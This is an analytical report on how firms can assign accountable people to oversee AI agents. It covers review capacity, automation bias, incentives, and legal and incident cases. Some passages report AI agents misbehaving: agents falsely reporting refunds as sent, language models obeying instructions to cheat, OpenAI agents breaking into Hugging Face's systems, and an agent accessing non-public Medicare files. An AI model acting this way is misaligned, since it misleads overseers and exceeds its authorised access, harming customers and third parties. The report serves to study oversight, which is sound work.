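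A firm can at least estimate how much attention its agents take. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long a robot stays active and how many robots one person can operate, then divide the first by the second to calculate the effort each robot requires. They therefore don't have to guess when someone is thinking about a robot. If each agent is active for 35 minutes per cycle and a manager can keep only four of them busy, each takes 35 ÷ 4, or nearly nine minutes of her time, even if she believes it takes five.

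### How much can one person check?

Even when an agent runs smoothly, somebody may need to read the work it produces. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

Suppose an insurer has 40 agents, each of which decides ten claims a day. Checking a decision takes six minutes, and the claims manager has six hours a day for it, so she can check 60 of the 400 decisions, or 15%. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the agents make eight errors a day. A random sample of 60 will contain 1.2 of them on average. If she catches 80% of the errors she sees, she stops about one a day and the other seven are issued uncorrected.

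She could do better by checking the riskiest decisions first. If half of the errors are among the 60 decisions she checks, she sees four and stops about three of them.

It is also useful to ask what would happen if she had only six agents, since she could then check everything they did:

| Arrangement | Decisions checked | Errors made per day | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
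| 6 agents | 60 of 60 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 agents, random checks | 60 of 400 | 8 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 40 agents, riskiest first | 60 of 400 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

When she checks work at random, she stops as many errors with six agents as with 40. The extra 34 agents add almost seven errors a day that reach customers, and she answers for all of them.

Some of these assumptions are generous. People tend to accept automated output without enough checking, so 80% may be too high for someone on her fiftieth decision of the day. Risk ranking also works only if the errors look risky. If the refund shop had ranked its decisions by the amount paid, the 300 wrongful refusals would have been at the bottom of the list, because they paid nothing.

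Faster checks might help. If she spent three minutes on each decision, she could check 120 of them, and she would stop more errors than before as long as she caught at least 40% of the errors in them. The right speed depends on the work. Spotting a wrong date may take 30 seconds, while spotting bad reasoning in a medical assessment might take an hour.

Random checks are also more valuable than the table suggests when errors have a common cause. Suppose all eight daily errors come from one outdated rule. Each error has a 12% chance of being in her sample and being caught (15% × 80%), so the chance that she catches at least one on a given day is

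1 − 0.88⁸ ≈ 64%

Over three days it is about 95%. Once she has found one, she can have the rule corrected and reopen the other cases. This is a good reason to keep some checks random even if most follow a risk ranking. Random checks are fairly good for discovering that an agent keeps making the same mistake, though they are poor at stopping one-off mistakes.

A DRI can delegate oversight, so the insurer could hire people to read every decision. At six minutes each, 400 decisions a day would take 40 hours to read, which is nearly seven people's work. The manager could then answer for 40 agents with much more confidence, but much of the saving from using agents would go on the checkers' salaries.

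### When agents check other agents

Most firms would prefer to have another AI system check the decisions. It can read all 400 and pass the doubtful ones to the manager. Suppose it flags 70% of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. She receives about 45 decisions a day, of which 5.6 are wrong. She has time to check all 45 and stops about 4.5 of these errors, compared with 3.2 under the risk ranking.

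False alarms can easily erase this advantage. If the checker wrongly flagged 20% of the correct decisions, she would receive 84 flagged decisions and have time for only 60. She would stop 3.2 errors, so the checker would be no better than the ranking.

Adding a second AI checker helps only if it notices what the first one missed. Let *m* be the share of errors that each checker misses and *r* the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

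*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 30% and *r* at 0, 9% of errors get past both checkers, or 0.7 a day. That rises to 1.6 a day with *r* at 0.5, and to 2.4 with *r* at 1. One checker alone would also miss 2.4, so in that last case the insurer gains nothing by paying for a second.

The same calculation applies to the agent and its checker. If the refund shop's checker had read the same outdated policy text as the agent, it would have approved all 300 wrongful refusals, even if it had used a different supplier's model. The checker needed a different source of information, such as the return period on the shop's website. For some errors, ordinary software is better than either model, because a short program can compare a purchase date with a deadline without interpreting anything.

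Evidence from scientific reviewing suggests that AI checkers' findings overlap more than people's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, with 45 scientists judging the results. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no person had, the point was correct 81.8% of the time. One AI reviewer therefore adds a good deal to a human one, but further AI reviewers probably add less. The study measured overlap only in what reviewers found, and overlap in what they missed could be larger or smaller.

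*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who took part in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI research conference. More than half (53.9%) found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. These results are opinions, some from authors whose papers the AI had criticised, but they also support using AI alongside human checkers.

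### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

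The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after, and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and other trends at the company explain the rest of the increase. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

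The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This resembles the case of the claims manager with her 60 checks. When more work arrived, the amount of careful checking didn't increase, and the additional work went through on a quick approval or an automated review.

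The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is the study's best evidence for trusting automated review, and it counts against the assumption that less human reading must mean worse code. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues also note that their measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain later.

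The number of errors can also grow when the error rate doesn't. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew about 1.4-fold while pull requests grew 1.8-fold. If a DRI's agents double their output at the same error rate, the DRI has twice as many errors to answer for, and more customers receive wrong decisions.

The company had modern tools, many new projects and no cap on AI spending, so other firms may not see the same gains. Its results also cover only code, which developers can test automatically, unlike work such as an insurer's letter to a widow.

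### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) turn this bottleneck into a general theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of it people can verify. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and systems accumulate knowledge, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The amount of work that agents can do but people can't afford to check therefore keeps growing.

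They sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. Tasks that are cheap to automate are safe to hand to agents if firms can also afford to verify the results. They are dangerous when verification is too expensive, because firms will be tempted to hand them over anyway.

Suppose each agent saves the insurer $100 a day, and each wrong decision costs the insurer $200 and the customer $1,000. Going from six agents to 40 saves the insurer another $3,400 a day but lets through 6.8 more wrong decisions. These cost the insurer $1,360 and its customers $6,800. The insurer still gains $2,040, so it has a reason to add the agents even though it and its customers are worse off overall. A DRI whose bonus depends only on the insurer's profit would make the same choice.

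Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. They expect a shortage of human checkers too. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it. Firms are giving that routine work to agents, so in ten years the insurer may have nobody under 40 who has ever decided a claim.

This argument is theoretical, and its main assumption may be too pessimistic, because a person doesn't always need to check every output. A small random sample can reveal a repeated error, and a program can confirm that a payment matches an order. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review replaced a lot of human review without an increase in the rate of reverts. The theory fits best where errors are all different, take a long time to appear and need an expert to recognise them, so it applies better to legal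 advice than to refunds.

### Published ratios

Consultants and software companies have suggested much higher numbers than the two to four agents that developers typically run. In *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, McKinsey says one manager with a small human team "could orchestrate hundreds of agents". It presents this as a possibility, without evidence for the number. The post describes projects at a beverage company, a homebuilder and a grocery retailer, but not how many agents anyone supervised. McKinsey also expects that managers may have fewer people under them at first, and warns that firms will lose their best staff if they reduce people to checking AI output, which makes it harder to solve the problem by hiring seven checkers.

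A more specific claim, usually credited to McKinsey, is that two to five people can supervise 50 to 100 agents, or between ten and 50 agents per person. If each agent needs five minutes of attention at a time, one person can handle ten only if they run alone for 45 minutes, and 50 only if they run alone for about four hours. Some agents can run that long, but people also need time to check their work. If each agent produces ten outputs a day and each output takes six minutes to check, someone with six hours a day for checking can cover 60% of the work of ten agents and 12% of the work of 50. The ratio may be realistic for simple, low-risk tasks, but it means little without the error rate and the share of work that people check.

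Microsoft's "human-agent ratio" is even harder to test. The term refers to the balance between people and agents that a firm should look for, but it gives a manager no way to judge whether she has too many agents. Even the research on robots doesn't provide a standard number. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft could do alone.

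A firm would do better to start from the number of errors it can accept. Suppose the insurer decides that no more than two wrong decisions a day should reach customers. With random checks and a 2% error rate, the claims manager can answer for 14 agents. Together they make 2.8 errors a day, and she catches about one. If better testing cuts the error rate to 0.5%, all 40 agents together make only two errors a day, and she can answer for all of them without doing any more checking.

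## Does naming a person improve the work, or only supply someone to blame?

On the assumptions used so far, the insurer's claims manager catches 80% of the errors she reads. She might read more carefully and catch more if she is named as the DRI and knows she will have to explain the errors that get through. But the agents and the checking might stay the same, in which case the firm has only decided in advance to blame her for the failures of a system she can't control.

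### Do accountable people check more?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how strong this bias can be. Eighty students steered a simple flight simulator while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

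The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the other instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 events, against 84 for the others.

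In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help. Students did a similar flight task, and some expected to have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for something narrower, such as response time, didn't bring the same benefit. A firm that questions its DRI only about how quickly the agents process refunds may therefore get fast refunds without much checking.

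The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the accountability that the researchers imposed on pilots had no significant effect on performance. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. A firm can't be sure that writing someone's name in a register will make them feel accountable.

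Accountability may matter most when the automation is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

There are few experiments like these. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two earlier ones on accountability and automation, and added another with 40 people who played a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. Scores differed significantly between the groups, but the second group may have treated the game as practice. Wilkins also pointed out that most experiments are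 short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. This matters for a DRI, who has to stay careful for months.

In most of these experiments, being accountable meant that participants expected to explain themselves to a researcher. Nobody risked losing a job, so the results support asking a DRI for explanations more than threatening her with dismissal.

### Which kinds of accountability help?

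*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research on judgement, most of which didn't involve automation, and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their opinion.

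Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He added that for accountability to help, people need to respect the audience they answer to and must not feel under pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Joan, the DRI for the refund shop, meets only some of these conditions. She accepted the role before the agents started work, but she probably knows what her boss wants to hear. If he has spent all year talking about the cost of refunds, she can prepare a good explanation for rejecting claims and none for paying them. The shop could avoid this by having an internal auditor pick a few cases each month, without warning, and ask how the agents reached each decision.

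People at work tend to satisfy their audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to their audience over the most accurate information. It also made them more confident, whether or not they were right. A later review by Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the other effects researchers have linked to accountability.

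Telling someone they are responsible may also have no effect. In an experiment with software that helps select job applicants, people who learned about the system's errors checked its output more, but people who learned about their own responsibility did not. On this evidence, the shop would do better to show its weekend supervisor the 300 wrongful refusals than to remind him of his duties.

### Better agents invite less effort

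Even a careful DRI may stop checking her agents' work as they improve. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains why with a model in which a person can either accept an AI's recommendation or make the effort to check it.

In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth $10 to the claims manager and checking costs her $1 of effort, so she checks only if the chance of an error is above 10%. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, she checks everything and, assuming her checks are perfect, no errors get through. If the supplier cuts the AI's error rate to 8%, she stops checking, and the share of wrong decisions rises from zero to 8% even though the AI has improved.

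Making her accountable can change this. If a correct decision is now worth $20 to her, she checks whenever the error rate is above 5%, so she resumes checking the improved AI. But she will stop once the error rate falls to 4%, which is a problem if each error costs a customer much more than $20.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from a survey that had measured people's maths skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75%, and each knew how accurate theirs was. Another group had a perfect AI, and a fourth had none. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20, on top of pay that averaged about $40 an hour.

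Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% AI. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They also decided correctly more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit.

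This is good evidence that better AI can make people less attentive, even when they are paid for accuracy. It is weaker evidence for giving people worse AI, because recruiters with either imperfect AI did better than those with none, and recruiters with the perfect AI did best. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but he didn't test larger bonuses.

Small inconveniences can also discourage checking. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, people who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI's error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag it. People's attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance, and sceptics caught more errors. An insurer that wants careful reviewers could choose sceptical ones and make "reject" as easy to click as "approve".

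People who come to rely on AI because it performs well may also keep relying on it when it performs badly. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

People in charge of agents probably also tend to stop checking a reliable system, because students, pilots and recruiters show the same tendency on quite different tasks. The benefits of accountability are less certain to carry over. Skitka's students could compare the aid with gauges that were never wrong, while someone reading an agent's refund decision may have nothing as reliable to check it against. Agents may also act before anyone looks at their work.

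The students also did the checking themselves, so they were more like the weekend supervisor than like Joan, who arranges the checking and answers for it. Recent experiments with people who direct agents, such as the *ParallelPilot* test, have measured output and feelings of control, but not the effect of making someone accountable. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned DRIs to some agent clusters and compared their results with those of clusters without one.

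### Delegation and dishonesty

Accountability for results can also tempt a DRI to let agents cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people did tasks in which they could earn more by lying. In one, they reported a die roll, and higher numbers paid more. They either reported it themselves or had a machine do it.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the result themselves, but only 12–16% were when they delegated the task by choosing a general goal between accuracy and profit. Participants also sought more cheating when they could choose the machine's training data. Both methods let them get a lie without explicitly asking for one. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, had similarly warned that military software could weaken users' sense of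 moral responsibility.

Köbis and colleagues found that people giving written instructions didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But language models were far more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat fully. Explicitly prohibiting cheating on the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

This could easily happen at the refund shop. If Joan tells the agents to "cut refund spending by 10%", they may wrongly refuse some refunds, even though she never asked them to. A clerk might complain about the instruction, but an agent is less likely to. Naming Joan the DRI would make this worse if her bonus depended on refund costs.

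But Joan, unlike people in an online experiment, could be required to justify her settings to an employer. The shop should record the exact goal she gives the agents and have her answer for its wording as well as for the refund totals. It would then be harder for her to benefit from a vague instruction.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This is usually the nearest human operator. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at a person's expense.

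One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it did. The operators thought the valve had closed, misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

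The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. But it also criticised their training, the procedures they followed and the design of the control room.

Someone who oversees agents can be in much the same position. Agents sometimes make false reports, as in *Agents of Chaos*. If a dashboard shows "refund sent" because an agent said it sent the refund, the supervisor has no more reason to investigate than the operators did.

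Detailed records could help or harm such a supervisor. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends that a person approve every high-stakes or irreversible action and that a log record their name and the time. It also recommends showing approvers how confident the AI is, partly because this creates evidence of what they knew. Keeping such records is fair if approvers had time to investigate, but if they had ten seconds per case, the records mainly make it easier to blame them for something they had no real chance to prevent.

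Naming a DRI can protect these people. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role should answer for its design, and a reviewer only for decisions they can actually make. At the refund shop, this makes Joan, rather than the weekend supervisor, the first to answer for complaints.

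But Joan can become a crumple zone too. If the operations director refuses to pay for tests and the agents then fail, she takes the blame instead of him because her name is on the register. Most of the technology executives in IBM's survey reported a similar mismatch between responsibility and control.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and shifting the blame to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

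Green wrote about governments, whose decisions can take away people's liberty or benefits. A refund decision is less serious and easier to reverse, so a shop doesn't need a public review. But his argument about false reassurance applies to any firm that says "we have a DRI" instead of testing whether anyone can catch the agents' mistakes.

If an agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of its proposals. So a high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor oversight, although an adviser quoted by ITPro says that a reviewer who approves 99% of an AI's proposals is probably a rubber stamp. The shop would learn more by planting 20 wrong decisions in the weekend queue. If the supervisor catches only four of them, the oversight is poor, whatever the approval rate.

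*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats automation bias as a problem of users, technical design and organisations. Naming a DRI directly affects only the person named, so it can't fix a misleading dashboard or an overloaded team unless that person can change them.

### When should a failure cost the DRI money?

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) examines when pay should depend on results. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that a result should affect someone's pay only if it reveals something about their effort that the firm's other information doesn't.

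In the simplest version, the DRI is either careful or careless, and the firm sees only the result. The best pay, *s*, for each result satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*) = *λ* + *μ*(1 − *P*(result | careless)/*P*(result | careful))

Here *u*′(*s*) is how much she values an extra dollar when her pay is *s*. The constant *λ* is set so that she accepts the job, and *μ* so that care is worth the effort. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how her pay should vary with the result. Her pay should fall after a result that is much more likely when she is careless, and shouldn't change after one that is equally likely either way.

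For example, suppose that 20% of careless DRIs and 5% of careful ones have mass wrongful refusals in a given year. The ratio is 4, so it makes sense for Joan's bonus to depend on them. A power cut at the AI supplier might affect 3% of each group. The ratio is 1, so a power cut shouldn't reduce her bonus, even if it stops more refunds. Penalising her for bad luck wouldn't make her more careful, but it would make the job riskier, so the shop would have to pay her more to accept it.

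Other information can change the assessment. If half of all DRIs are careless, the figures above mean that 80% of those who have mass refusals are careless. Suppose that 95% of the careful DRIs in this group and 30% of the careless ones had tested their agents beforehand. If Joan's records show that she ran the tests, the chance that she was careless falls to about 56%. If she didn't run them, it rises to 98%. The same failure can therefore justify very different consequences for two DRIs.

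Other firms' results can also help in judging Joan. If a supplier's update breaks every customer's refund agents on the same morning, Joan's failure is weak evidence about her performance, but it is much stronger evidence if the update breaks only hers.

In Holmström's theory, the firm designs the contract so that the person will choose to be careful, and therefore already expects a failure to be bad luck. It still has to impose the penalty, because otherwise she would have no reason to be careful next time. This is a good argument for modest penalties that both sides agree in advance, but a poor one for sacking somebody in public to show that the firm takes failure seriously.

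### Results, steps and hidden incidents

A firm can judge its DRI by results, such as the number of wrongful refusals, or by the steps she took, such as testing the agents. Judging by steps protects her from bad luck, but it can encourage her to do only what is required. She might run the required 20 test claims every month without checking whether they still cover the current refund policy. Judging by results gives her a reason to look for gaps in the tests, but it punishes her if she was careful and unlucky.

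Some direct evidence comes from forecasting. In a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand people, those who answered for the accuracy of their forecasts became more accurate than those who answered for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. But the people who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively. Those who answered for both were more accurate than people who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than people who answered only for accuracy.

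Forecasters learn fairly often whether they were right. A DRI for refunds can too, because customers complain and the shop can audit a sample, so it would be reasonable to judge Joan partly by her error rate. But if a cluster might cause one disaster in ten years, the firm can learn almost nothing about the DRI's care from a good year, and it has to look mainly at the steps the DRI took.

Judging by results also gives people a reason to hide bad ones. Suppose Joan loses $1,000 of her bonus if she reports a failure. If she hides it, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and she loses $5,000. Hiding it costs her $500 on average, which is less than reporting it. The shop could reduce the penalty for reported failures to below $500 or make discovery more likely by keeping logs that she can't edit, and it would be wise to do both.

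Software companies have gone further with blameless reviews, often called blameless postmortems. John Allspaw's *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) describes how the online marketplace Etsy used them. After an outage, the engineers involved can explain without fear of punishment what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected to happen. Allspaw reasoned that engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that others need to prevent the same failure. Google recommends a similar practice in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), and its reviews assign each repair to a named owner.

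A blameless review still needs someone to explain the failure and make sure the repairs happen, so it isn't necessarily incompatible with GitLab's practice of usually blaming the DRI. Joan could lead the review of the 300 refusals, apologise to customers and add a test for policy changes without losing any of her bonus. The shop could reserve penalties for hiding an incident, or for promising a repair and never making it. If the same failure happened again six months later because she hadn't added the test, it would be much better evidence of how careful she is than the first failure was.

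The case for blameless reviews rests mostly on the experience of companies that use them, not on controlled experiments. Hospital research does support the concern about hidden errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that nursing units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors, and concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes. A firm that pays its DRIs for having few reported incidents may therefore reward them for hiding incidents.

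### What a DRI needs

The informativeness principle also shows what a DRI needs for the role to be fair. If she can't affect whether the agents fail, a failure is equally likely whether or not she is careful, and penalising her for it achieves nothing. She can affect it only if she has the authority to act, the information to know when to act, enough time, and the competence to judge the work. A firm can test each of these before the agents start:

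| Condition | What happens without it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She sees the problem but can't stop or change the agents | Ask her to halt the cluster and reject a proposed change |
| Information | She learns about the problem from customers | Pick a decision and ask her to find the evidence and rules behind it |
| Time | She approves work she hasn't considered | Compare the hours of checking required with the hours available |
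| Competence | She reads a wrong decision and thinks it is right | Plant errors and count how many she and her staff catch |

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends much the same arrangements for smaller companies, including a business owner, a technical owner, an audit trail and a kill switch. Nobody has yet tested its proposed framework in the field. ITPro's experts likewise say that a workflow's owner must be able to change or suspend it. A kill switch isn't enough, though, if a DRI can expect a furious call from the sales director for using it on a busy weekend.

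Joan doesn't need to meet every condition alone. Pete can provide the technical knowledge and the supervisors can provide the time for checking, as long as she can choose what they check and get more help when they fall behind. She then mainly needs to know which questions to ask.

These conditions matter more for penalties than for explanations. Joan can reasonably be required to explain a power cut at the supplier that she couldn't have prevented, including how many customers it affected and when service will return. Taking away her bonus for it would be harder to justify. Similarly, penalties for senior managers under UK financial regulation depend on whether they took "reasonable steps".

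One argument for making a DRI bear the loss even when she lacks control is that it gives her a strong reason to demand a stop switch and a budget for tests before she accepts the role. This can work for an executive who can refuse, but it works badly for a middle manager who learns of her appointment only when she finds her name in Entra, or who will lose her job if she refuses. If Joan asks for the power to stop the agents and the operations director won't give it to her, he should be the DRI.

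## Who has answered when agents caused harm, and what does the law require?

When AI systems have caused harm, the company has usually answered in public and made any payments. The people who ran the systems have mostly stayed anonymous. The table compares five cases. The first two involved a chatbot and a report written partly with AI, which aren't agents in the strict sense.

| Case | What happened | Person known to be responsible inside the firm | Who answered in public | Who paid |
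|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022–24 | A chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund rule | None | The company, before a tribunal | Air Canada, C$812.02 |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | A report for the government contained AI errors | None | The company | Deloitte, through a partial refund |
| Amazon, 2026 | Outages, one of which Amazon linked to AI tools | Reportedly, a senior engineer for each AI-assisted change | The company | No known payment to customers |
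| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents broke into another company's systems | None | The company | No known compensation |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | An agent accessed non-public government files | None | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | No known fine or compensation |

### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to another page on the site, they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt believed the chatbot, flew, applied within a week of booking and didn't get the discount.

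In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid for two flights and the C$979.48 they would have cost at the reduced rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

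The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. It thought customers could reasonably rely on a company's own website, and they had no reason to trust one page more than another. This is a useful limit on Promise Theory, under which Burgess gives the end user the final responsibility for choosing to use a service at all.

The decision doesn't identify anyone at Air Canada as the chatbot's owner. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent in a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. As at the refund shop, an automated system contradicted the official policy until a customer complained. A DRI who tested the chatbot against the policy page might have found the mistake first. Rivers didn't need to know whose job that was, because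 he only had to decide whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care.

The case has become the standard example of a company answering for its AI, though the dispute was over only C$812. In an email to other lawyers the week after the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also didn't explain its main argument or supply the contract terms it relied on, which made the tribunal's job easy. A better-prepared company might put up a stronger defence.

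### Deloitte and Amazon

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for Australia's employment department, which published it in 2025. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the report misstated a Federal Court judgment and allegedly cited works that don't exist. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, deleted those citations, issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

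The refund settled the matter between Deloitte and its client, but the public didn't learn from it who should have checked the references. Deloitte may have dealt with that privately. A consultancy has a good reason not to identify the person publicly, since it sells the work under its own name and wants clients to trust the whole firm.

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, so that each of these changes would have a named approver in advance. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI.

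Even if the report is right, such a rule creates approvers rather than DRIs. A senior engineer who approves 30 changes a week answers for 30 decisions, but may have no say over which tools the team uses or how fast it must work. If she has only two minutes for each change, she could easily become a moral crumple zone. The rule would also use up checking time that is already scarce.

### OpenAI's agents

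During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of losing control of AI, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. With that many involved, it would make little sense to blame a single agent.

OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This helped outsiders find out what the agents had done. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named anyone who answered for the evaluation.

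While reviewing its past training and test runs, OpenAI found an earlier incident in Australia. An internal agent researching medical spending had accessed non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal information.

It took OpenAI a long time to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, gives these dates in Australian time:

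| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days later, so part of the delay happened inside the government.

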